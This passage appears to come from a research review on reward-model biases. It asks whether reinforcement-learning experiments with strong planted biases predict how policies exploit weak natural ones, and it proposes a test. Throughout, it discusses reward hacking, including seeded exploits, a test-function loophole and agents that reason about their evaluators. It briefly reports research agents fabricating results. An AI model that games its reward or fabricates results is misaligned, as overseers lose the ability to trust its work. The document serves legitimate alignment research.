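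It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. A language model that lengthens an answer may also fix a mistake or improve the wording. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by having GPT-4o add the feature to an answer, then remove it from the result. They compare the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting should be present in both.

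They made 100 such pairs for each of five features and scored them with four reward models, all trained on the same preference data. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

| Feature added | Reward models favour the version with it | People favour it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists and structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
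| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Whether a reward model is biased depends on what people prefer. The reward models were almost indifferent to jargon, but people disliked it, so a policy could add jargon without losing as much reward as it should. The reward models' preference of nearly 90% for lists may not be a bias, since people shared it.

Despite similar averages, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on about 41% of the flattery pairs, although noise in the human judgments accounts for part of this. Language models that compared the answers directly, as many judges do, favoured flattery in 75% to 85% of pairs.

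### Biases strong enough to outweigh a correct answer

A second kind of test sets a feature against correctness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then had a language model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer equally often before and after the expansion.

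The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. The flattery test added a user's wrong guess to the prompt and measured how often the reward model favoured an answer that agreed with it, using only questions the reward model got right without the guess.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins, normal length | Correct answer wins, expanded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Favours the user's wrong guess |
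| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect answers of normal length, but it usually chose the correct answer when it was longer than the incorrect one. The recent models favour shorter answers instead. Their developers trained them not to favour long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this training overcorrected.

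When the prompt listed several options, accuracy also depended on whether the correct one came first or last. For Skywork-Llama-8B the difference was 24 points on school mathematics, 2 to 3 points on two other datasets and zero on a fourth. A policy can't reorder the options in a question, but it could learn to favour the first one when its answer is uncertain. This would increase its reward much more on some kinds of prompt than on others.

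These are large effects on accuracy, but they don't show how large the bias is in units of reward. If the reward model gives correct and incorrect answers nearly the same score, a tiny penalty for length can reverse their order.

### Converting natural biases to the planted scale

The standard deviation of reward is the natural unit for comparing bonuses, because GRPO divides by it. The bonus for "absolutely" was 0.5 standard deviations, and CHERRL's bonuses of 0.3 to 1.0 were at least 0.6 to 2 standard deviations.

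For length, a conversion is possible because Fein and colleagues also report how strongly length and reward correlate among 64 responses to the same prompt. If the relation is a straight line with correlation r, a response that is one standard deviation longer scores r standard deviations higher on average. On general instructions, r was 0.134 for Skywork-Llama-8B. To gain half a standard deviation of reward, a response would have to be longer by

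$$\frac{0.5}{0.134} \approx 3.7 \text{ standard deviations of length}$$

The same calculation gives 3.0 for DeBERTa, 5.7 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 7.7 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. AllenAI-Llama-8B has a small negative correlation, so longer responses score slightly lower.

The conversion assumes the line continues far beyond the usual range of lengths. It also treats the whole correlation as bias, although longer responses may be better or worse in other ways. The responses came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so another policy could give different values.

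The comparison must also be between responses to the same prompt, because GRPO never compares responses across prompts. When Fein and colleagues pooled the responses to all prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.32. Some prompts call for longer answers, and the responses to them also receive higher scores.

A direct conversion from paired responses is possible for one artificial feature, frequent use of the word "AI". Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, had GPT-4.1-mini write 1,000 pairs of similar responses with and without the word. They had trained one reward model on preference data in which, whenever only one of the two responses contained "AI", that response was almost always the preferred one. It gave responses with the word an average of 5.84 and those without it 5.23, with a standard deviation of 1.68:

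$$\frac{5.84 - 5.23}{1.68} \approx 0.36$$

Three other reward models, which used methods meant to resist misleading features, learned biases of 0.15 to 0.66 from the same kind of data. Four independent reward models penalised the word by about 0.5 to 0.75. These figures are in units of the standard deviation over all prompts, so the effect within a GRPO group is probably larger.

| Bias | Size in standard deviations of reward | Basis |
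| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted: "absolutely" | 0.5 | Bonus per response |
| Planted: CHERRL | At least 0.6 to 2 | Bonus per response |
| Length, general instructions | −0.06 to +0.17 | Per standard deviation of length, within a prompt |
| Length, school mathematics | −0.02 to +0.30 | Per standard deviation of length, within a prompt |
| "AI", learned from skewed preferences | +0.15 to +0.66 | Difference between paired responses, all prompts |
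| "AI", independent reward models | −0.5 to −0.75 | Difference between paired responses, all prompts |
| Flattery, vagueness, jargon, lists, position | Unknown | Published results give only preference shares or accuracy |

The shares can't be used to fill the last row, because a reward model can favour a feature consistently by a small margin or inconsistently by a large one. In the test with "AI", a reward model called InfoRM favoured one version in 87% of pairs, and another called QRM favoured the opposite version in 70%, yet the average differences were almost the same size, at 0.50 and 0.53 standard deviations. Researchers could settle the matter by publishing the reward differences they already have, along with the spread of rewards within each prompt.

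A trigger's correlation with the reward depends on how common the trigger is, as well as on the size of its bonus. If answers with and without a trigger are equally good, a planted bonus of half a standard deviation has a correlation of 0.07 with the reward when 2% of responses contain the trigger, and 0.24 when half do. A correlation of 0.1 can therefore come from a large bonus that few responses receive or from a small effect present in all of them. Length has the second kind of effect. Responses differ in length from the first training step, so a policy doesn't have to find the bias by chance, as it does with a rare phrase.

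### What makes natural biases diffuse

A bias is diffuse when the undeserved reward is spread over many features, each of which adds little reward and also carries some information about quality. Writing style is an example of a diffuse bias. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response was of that model by comparing the probability it assigned to the text with the probabilities the other models assigned. The correlations with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, so a single model's style accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. The strongest correlation was 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation.

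They treat these correlations as contamination of the reward, but the correlations may partly reflect real differences in quality. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which might be better text. The responses also answered different prompts, so the correlations could be smaller among responses to the same prompt, as they were for length.

Small effects can add up. If ten independent features each have a correlation of 0.1 with reward, a policy that shifts all ten by one standard deviation in the favoured direction raises its reward by one standard deviation, twice the bonus for "absolutely". No single feature would look important in a test. Nobody has counted how many such features a real reward model has, and they are unlikely to be independent.

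The preference data help explain why reward models learn these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses in a sample of the training data used lists, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model that learns these regularities will predict human choices slightly better, but it may apply them where they don't hold. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

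Very little data may be enough to create such a bias. Hahm and colleagues took an ordinary preference dataset and mixed in pairs where only the better response contained "AI". Once these pairs made up 5% of the data, selecting responses with the resulting reward model increased use of the word about as much as selecting with one trained on the original skewed dataset.

Only some biases can be removed from a reward model without losing useful information. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates, for example, expanded answers from normal ones, and removed it. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this raised accuracy on expanded answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and left accuracy on normal ones unchanged. The same method corrected hedging bias, and it corrected position bias in some of the models.

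The correction could not reduce the reward model's bias toward agreeing with the user without also making it less responsive to correct suggestions. On one set of varied tasks, it reduced how often a user's wrong suggestion swayed Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced how often a user's correct suggestion fixed the model's error, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The model apparently relied on the same internal signal for flattery and for using correct information from the user.

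### How correlated features move together

The KL-penalised policy from the theory section shows what correlations between features do. Suppose the features are normally distributed among the starting policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training then shifts the average of feature i by

$$\text{shift}_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,w_j$$

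Here w_j is the reward for one standard deviation of feature j, β is the strength of the drift penalty, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between features i and j among the starting policy's responses. A feature can therefore become more common because it is rewarded directly or because it is correlated with other features that are rewarded.

For example, suppose length and confident wording each have a weight of 0.1, and β is also 0.1. A developer then removes the reward for length completely.

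| Correlation of length and confidence | Shift in length, before and after | Shift in confidence, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | +0.5, then −0.5 | +0.5, then +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0, then 0 | +1.0, then +1.0 |
| +0.5 | +1.5, then +0.5 | +1.5, then +1.0 |

If longer answers tend to be less confident, the reward for length limits the shift in confidence. Removing the length reward then doubles that shift, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. If longer answers tend to be more confident, answers keep getting longer even after the length reward is removed. Removing it works as intended only if length and confidence are uncorrelated.

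### Correcting one bias and strengthening another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed such an effect in training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B for 600 steps, with four random seeds per setting. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens to discourage long answers. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

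The paired tests suggest a reason. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a direct answer above a hedged one in at least 87% of cases on every dataset, even when it had ranked the answers wrongly. Dropping a hedge therefore earns reward whether or not the answer is correct, and it also reduces the length penalty. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from having less room to reason before answering.

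The penalty was also large. Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards had a standard deviation of 9.4 in the test with the word "AI". By that measure, the penalty for 100 extra tokens was roughly 0.4 or 0.9 standard deviations, about the size of the planted bonus for "absolutely". A weaker penalty, closer to the reward model's natural length bias, might have had a much smaller side effect.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and argue that the usual tests can't detect it. Developers estimate a correction on a fixed set of responses and then check it on similar ones, where it is almost guaranteed to work. Training produces different responses, in which the features may be correlated differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every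 response is known. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out these two failures. They recommend measuring correctness and several features after training or after selecting high-scoring responses.

### A feature that spreads without a reward for it

The formula also implies that a feature with no weight, or even a small negative one, can spread if it correlates with quality. Hahm and colleagues tested this by changing the policy instead of the judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that about half of its responses to prompts containing "can you" were helpful and mentioned "AI" repeatedly, while the rest were unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it.

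They then used best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward came from the four independent reward models, all of which had penalised the word "AI" in the paired test. Yet the share of selected responses containing the word rose with N for all four. Among the policy's own responses, those with the word scored 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations higher because they were much better in other ways, which far outweighed the penalty for the word.

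Another test varied how strongly the word "AI" correlated with response quality, this time using reward models trained on rankings of each policy's own responses. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 11% to 33% as N increased from 1 to 16 when those responses were only slightly better than the rest, but it did not rise when they were about equally good.

The evidence for independent reward models comes from selection, which can only choose among responses the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning might also make the word more common at first, since GRPO reinforces every token of a good response. But it could later teach the policy to avoid the penalty by writing equally good answers without the word. Hahm and colleagues did not train a policy against the independent reward models, so it is unknown how long one would keep using the word.

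Policies were trained against reward models that had learned to favour the word "AI". In the policy built to link "AI" with quality, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. In two ordinary models without that link, it rose from 10% to 21% and from 11% to 15% by the time their answers were best. The runs differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the link contributed much of the increase to 100%.

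A bonus added independently of quality can't reproduce this effect. If the trigger is equally common in good and bad answers, it is uncorrelated with quality. Apart from chance, only the bonus then makes it spread, so an experimenter can attribute the whole increase to α. In the selection experiment, "AI" became more common even though its effective bonus was already negative. No value of α describes that result, because it came from a correlation in the policy's responses rather than an error in the judge. It also isn't exploitation under the definition used for planted biases, since the judge doesn't reward the word.

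## Whether results from strong planted biases carry over to weak natural ones

Experiments with strong planted biases are a reasonable guide to which of several flaws a policy will exploit first. They are a poor guide to when it will exploit a weak natural flaw, or whether it will do so at all. Predicting the effect of a weak flaw from a curve measured on strong ones requires four assumptions:

- Researchers know the curve's shape well enough to extend it to smaller doses.
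- The same process drives exploitation at low and high doses.
- Planted and natural doses share a common scale.
- A bias has the same effect alone as it has among many others.

### Extending the curve to a small bonus

For the lexical bias on HealthBench, Wang and colleagues placed the onset at steps 133, 91 and 70 for bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, respectively. A natural bias might be worth only 0.05. Several simple curves pass close to the three onsets but give very different onsets for a bonus of 0.05. The table shows arithmetic based on three runs, not a statistical fit.

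| Curve | Onset at bonus α | At 0.5 (measured: 91) | At 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law through the end points | 70 / α^0.53 | 101 | 346 |
| Constant plus an inverse term, through the end points | 43 + 27/α | 97 | 583 |
| Inverse relation below 0.3 | 40/α | – | 798 |
| Threshold at 0.125, through all three points | 54 + 13.8/(α − 0.125) | 91 | Never |

The exact fit of the threshold curve is no evidence for it, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can nearly always pass through three points. The middle run reached its onset at step 91, and the resulting curve predicts that a bonus of 0.05 would never reach onset. If the middle run had reached its onset at step 97 instead, the same formula would put the threshold at zero and the onset for a bonus of 0.05 at step 583. The prediction therefore depends on a difference of six steps in a single run that was not repeated.

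Step 346 is probably too early an estimate of the onset for a bonus of 0.05. Halving the bonus from 1.0 to 0.5 multiplied the onset step by 1.3, while the smaller cut from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplied it by almost 1.5. GRPO's normalization would produce this pattern, because a small bonus adds little to the spread of rewards. Below 0.3, the onset step should become close to inversely proportional to the bonus, which gives about 800 steps. That estimate still assumes that using the phrase doesn't lower the clean reward. By the rough conversion used earlier for self-praise, the phrase's odds ratios of 0.79 to 0.91 might correspond to a loss of 0.02 to 0.04 in clean reward. This loss is small relative to a bonus of 0.3, but it would cancel between a third and four fifths of a bonus of 0.05.

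Extrapolating the format results to smaller bonuses gives an absurd answer. The three-part structure spread at almost the same pace with every bonus, so a power law predicts that it would reach 20% prevalence at step 174 with a bonus of 0.05 and at step 185 with a bonus of 0.0001, which is 500 times smaller.

The published onset criterion would also create an artificial threshold. It requires a gap of at least 0.08 between proxy and clean reward, but a bonus of 0.05 cannot produce a gap above 0.05. Unless the experimenter rescaled the criterion, a run in which every answer contained the phrase would count as free of exploitation.

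### Extending exposure to natural starting rates

Lyu and colleagues put the natural exposure of their 14 patterns below 0.03 rewarded responses per step, while the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in their main runs was 1.92. If a pattern at 1.92 needs the whole run of 300 steps, the inverse rule gives

$$300 \times \frac{1.92}{0.03} \approx 19{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

For an exposure of 0.03, the line they fitted to their own onsets, ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x for onset step t and exposure x, gives about 10,400 steps. A fit that includes the two later onsets has a slope of −0.88, which would lower the estimate to about 5,000 if the two lines cross at an exposure of 4. However, that exposure of 0.03 is the total for all 14 patterns and assumes that the judge accepts every one. A single average pattern would have an exposure of at most 0.002, for which the inverse rule gives almost 290,000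 steps.

All these estimates assume that the starting rate still matters after thousands of steps, which is doubtful. In the two-pattern runs, the winning patterns were rewarded 2.1 to 3.4 times as often as their initial exposure implied, because training had already made them more common. Patterns that the judge rejected tended to become rarer. Over 19,000 steps, a policy might learn to solve the hard problems, which would leave a weak exploit with no advantage. It might also drift into a style of answer that makes the exploit much more likely.

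The rule can be far off in a different training setup. For the test-function loophole that Wong and colleagues studied, the fitted line would predict an onset after nearly 1,300 steps even if every early attempt had succeeded, but the model found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps.

Larger policies may find exploits by reasoning rather than by chance. A forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, argues that reward hacks used to be accidents of random exploration, whereas recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and act on it. Such a model could go from never producing an exploit to producing it regularly once a prompt reveals how the checker works. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests five frontier models in text games with built-in exploits, reports that hacking rates rise with task difficulty for most of the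 models and games. A starting rate measured on easy prompts would then be too low for hard ones. The inverse rule assumes one stable rate, which these policies may not have.

### What a weak bonus has to compete with

A weak bonus takes more trigger responses to outweigh chance differences in quality than a strong one does. Suppose the clean scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the trigger is rare. A bonus of 0.3 then raises the advantage of a trigger response by about 1.5 on average, and a bonus of 0.05 raises it by 0.25, while ordinary differences in quality vary the advantage by about 1. Over n trigger responses, the effect of the weak bonus adds up to 0.25n and that of chance differences to roughly √n, so the two are equal only after 16 responses. The effect of the strong bonus is larger than that of chance from the first response.

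A weak, rare trigger could disappear by chance before training reinforces it. Repeated runs with a strong bias should differ mainly in when exploitation starts. With a weak bias, they could also differ in whether it starts, so a single run would provide little evidence.

The supposedly clean judge also has natural flaws that a policy can exploit instead of the planted bonus. In CHERRL, the clean judge's average error is 0.095. If part of that error is systematic, a policy trained with a planted bonus of 0.05 might exploit it first. Experiments with a bonus of 0.5 would not show this.

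One study outside reinforcement learning suggests that the curve relating a bias's dose to its effect can differ in shape between biases. *Memory Contagion* (2026) varied the share of biased evaluations in the stored memories that an AI agent consults. The effect of a length bias rose steadily with that share. The effect of a bias towards authority peaked when 80% of the memories were biased and was about a quarter lower at 100%. The study found no safe share, but the smallest it reports is 20%, which is not a weak dose. Because the study changed no model's weights, it only gives a reason not to assume that all biases follow the same curve.

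### Putting planted and natural doses on one scale

A planted bonus of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the policy writes, but the strength of a natural bias depends on the responses used to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a feature as the feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation of the reward over a given set of responses. They stress that this coefficient depends on the reward model, the features and the set of responses together. As training changes the responses, the coefficient can change too, even if the reward model stays fixed. A length bias measured before training therefore applies only to the starting policy.

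Experimenters also choose strong biases because weak ones rarely produce a result within the budget. Lyu and colleagues wanted each additional judge to accept at least one of their strings on about 10% of problems, and they did not train against Qwen3.8-27B, which fell short. According to *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024), people who build image-classification benchmarks also usually make the misleading feature agree with the correct label in more than 95% of cases, which doesn't resemble the biases in real datasets.

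Planted and natural exploits can differ in kind as well as strength. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to collect reward hacks by AI research agents. The agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and the few natural cases covered only a few types, such as fabricating results. The final collection combines 41 transcripts with natural hacks and 128 in which the researchers inserted synthetic ones, so an average over it mostly describes the planted cases.

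### One strong bias or many weak ones

Natural biases come in large numbers, but in the theory section's model of training with a drift penalty, ten biases of 0.05 don't have the same effect as one of 0.5. The table gives the increase in average bonus once training has settled, with β = 0.1 and triggers that are independent of each other and of quality.

| Starting rate of each trigger | One bonus of 0.5 | Ten bonuses of 0.05 |
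| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +0.295 | +0.003 |
| 50% | +0.247 | +0.061 |

The single strong bias produces about 90 times as much exploitation as the ten weak ones when the triggers are rare, but only four times as much when each trigger already appears in half of all responses. Results from a strong planted phrase therefore overstate the danger from many rare, weak phrases. They are a better guide to diffuse features that are common from the start, such as length, though they still overstate the effect of those features.

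The model implies that, without a drift penalty, the policy will eventually exploit all ten weak biases, so only the timing would differ. None of the published experiments compares one strong bias with many weak ones. Wang and colleagues designed CHERRL so that it could combine several biases, but they planted only one per run.

### Evidence that predictions carry over

The best evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose judges had natural flaws, though the policy's exploits were seeded. They set the exposure level of 1.92 using four judges, then applied it to nine runs with three others. It correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit anything in eight of the nine runs. In all five runs with exploitation, the policy exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. One of the new judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted almost nothing except a lone bracket. Before training, Lyu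 and colleagues correctly predicted that the policy would exploit nothing in the run where the bracket had the lowest seeding dose.

Exposure also correctly predicted the winner in nine of the ten later runs with recorded predictions, and all nine onsets fell within the predicted range.

In a check on their setup, they compared an artificial flaw with natural ones, which is rarely done. They built a judge that accepted every unboxed answer, a much cruder flaw than any in the real judges. The policy exploited it from step 150, after about 300 accepted responses. For the natural flaws in the main runs, it took between 234 and 804. If planted flaws were much easier to learn, the policy should have needed far fewer accepted responses to learn this one, though the result comes from a single run.

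But these results carry over from some judges to others at similar doses, not from strong doses to weak ones. In every successful prediction of a winner, the winning exposure was above 1.9 and the policy was the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Objections and replies

A planted bonus is usually independent of quality, while natural biases are related to it. A simulation by Moya and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They fixed the checker's initial acceptance rate at two thirds and the share of accepted responses that were wrong at 30%, then changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness fell after a brief rise in one version but kept rising in another. A dose defined by the accepted responses alone would be the same in both versions.

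Better planting can answer part of this objection. An experimenter can choose triggers that tend to accompany good or bad answers, as Egashira and colleagues did, and can measure the association on the untrained policy. This works only for features that someone can name and count, not for similarities between responses that exist only inside the model.

Substitution raises a different problem. Pressure on one bias can move the policy towards another, and an experimenter who counts only the planted trigger will miss the change but can easily catch it by counting more features. Planted-bias experiments have an advantage here because a training run produces the changed responses that Lamparth and colleagues say researchers need to examine. Their impossibility proof concerns evaluations on a fixed set of responses. They also recommend using at least two different starting policies.

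Coverage, the share of problems on which a flaw works, is harder to deal with. Qwen3.8-27B, the judge that Lyu and colleagues left out, accepts the phrase "Thought process:" on 7 of 471 problems. Because it always picks its most likely output, its verdict on a given problem should hardly vary, so the phrase should work almost every time on that 1.5% of problems and almost never on the rest. With the phrase in 4.4% of responses, the exposure would be 0.17, and the timing line would put the onset near step 1,750. But an accurate judge accepts about 17% of the policy's answers to the hard problems, so the phrase would do far worse than the average answer, and the theory predicts that it would never take over. An experimenter can plant a flaw on a chosen share of prompts, as Li, Pandey and Chen did with their tiny model, but nobody has done this systematically with a large policy.

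The policy changes during training, and exposure measured at the start doesn't predict which pattern takes over later. Repeating the measurement during training would help. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses per measurement, about 5% of what a training run generates, so measuring five times would require about 25% more responses. Repeated measurements would still miss any exploit that nobody had thought to count.

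### Whether planted traits are unusually easy to find

Fine-tuning a trait into a model may change the model in ways that a natural trait would not. The published debate on this concerns model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a known trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that planted traits are unusually conspicuous. It compares 33 model organisms with the same models before fine-tuning, using the first five tokens of random web texts unrelated to the traits. The differences in internal activations were often enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

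Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, because the fine-tuning examples all share one theme. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model then learned the trait less well. They conclude that models fine-tuned on a single theme may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with more ordinary training.

Narrow training may instead damage a model so much that its planted trait becomes harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models with planted quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) using the logit lens, a simple tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. The tool revealed the quirk more readily in models that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The training method affected how much knowledge the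 models kept, so how easily a planted trait can be found depends on how researchers planted it.

Neither study compares planted traits with natural ones, and both examine reading a trait from a model rather than learning one through reinforcement learning. They are more relevant to seeded policies than to CHERRL, where the flaw was in the judge and the policy had no special fine-tuning. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Exposure still predicted the winner when the strings made up less than 4%, which is mild evidence that the result doesn't depend on heavy seeding.

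### Which results can be reused

Findings about mechanisms should carry over best from strong planted biases to weak natural ones. Whatever the strength of the bias, GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, and a checker's flaw gives an advantage only if the checker accepts responses with the trigger more often than the average response. Both mechanisms follow from the algorithm, although other influences may outweigh them when the bias is weak.

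The order in which triggers spread can carry over from strong biases to weak ones as long as the triggers barely lower quality. Suppose one trigger earns a bonus of 0.5 but lowers clean quality by 0.1, and a second, equally common trigger earns 0.3 without lowering quality. The net gains are 0.4 and 0.3, so the first trigger should spread first. If both bonuses are ten times smaller, the net gains are −0.05 and 0.03, and only the second trigger spreads. A ranking from strong biases can therefore reverse for weak ones, and measuring how much each trigger lowers clean quality would show when to expect this.

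Onset steps don't carry over, because they depend on the learning rate, the number of responses per step and the policy. Exposure levels such as 1.92 don't either, because they depend on the length of the run. Under Lyu and colleagues' timing line, a pattern needs an exposure of about 0.9 to reach its onset within 300 steps, but only about 0.1 within 3,000. The experiments with planted false acceptances showed that a checker's initial error rate isn't a reliable limit either.

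### An experiment that would answer the question

A better experiment would use a graded clean reward that a program can compute, such as the share of constraints a text meets, so that judge error could not hide a bonus of 0.05. The planted bonus could take six sizes: 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations of the clean reward within a group. This range covers the length biases measured in real reward models and overlaps with the planted bonuses in earlier experiments. The runs without a bonus would show how far the trigger spreads by itself, a comparison missing from the format results in CHERRL.

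Testing each of the six sizes at starting rates of 0.3%, 1.2% and 4% gives 18 combinations, or 90 runs with five seeds each. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the onsets scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.38 on a natural log scale. If seeds vary as much, the average of five runs would have a standard error of 0.17. That is small enough to distinguish an onset at step 346 from one at step 583, but not to reliably distinguish 583 from 798.

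Their main runs took 4.8 hours on average for 300 steps on one graphics card. At that speed, 90 runs of 3,000 steps would take about 4,300 hours, 18 times as many as their whole project took. Stopping each run once half of the responses contain the trigger would save much of this time. Runs that end without exploitation should count as "later than step 3,000" rather than "never".

The onset should depend only on the share of responses that contain the trigger, and the threshold should be the same for every bonus size. The experimenters should also publish the full curve, because an onset is hard to date when the trigger is already common. In CHERRL, words like "empower" appeared in answers to VerInstruct prompts before the model used them consistently, so the onset was much less certain in that run than in the lexical run on HealthBench.

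Another set of runs would compare one bonus of 0.5 with ten smaller, independent bonuses. The ten could be 0.05 each, which add up to the same maximum, or about 0.16 each, which add the same variance to the reward if all the triggers are equally common. Both versions are worth running because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. Some of the triggers should also tend to occur together, or with good answers, as natural features do.

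The decisive test would be to predict when exploitation begins for a natural flaw that was not used to fit the curve. Qwen3.8-27B is a convenient first case because the timing line and the theory give different predictions for it. With the phrase "Thought process:" seeded at 4%, a run of 3,000 steps would show whether exploitation begins near step 1,750 or not at all. A harder test would use no seeding. Researchers would measure several biases of a real reward model on paired responses, count how often the untrained policy shows each feature, and publish the expected order and range of onsets before training. They would also publish predictions based on bias size alone and on starting rate alone. If the combined prediction were no more accurate than those two, the curves from planted biases would not have improved the forecast.
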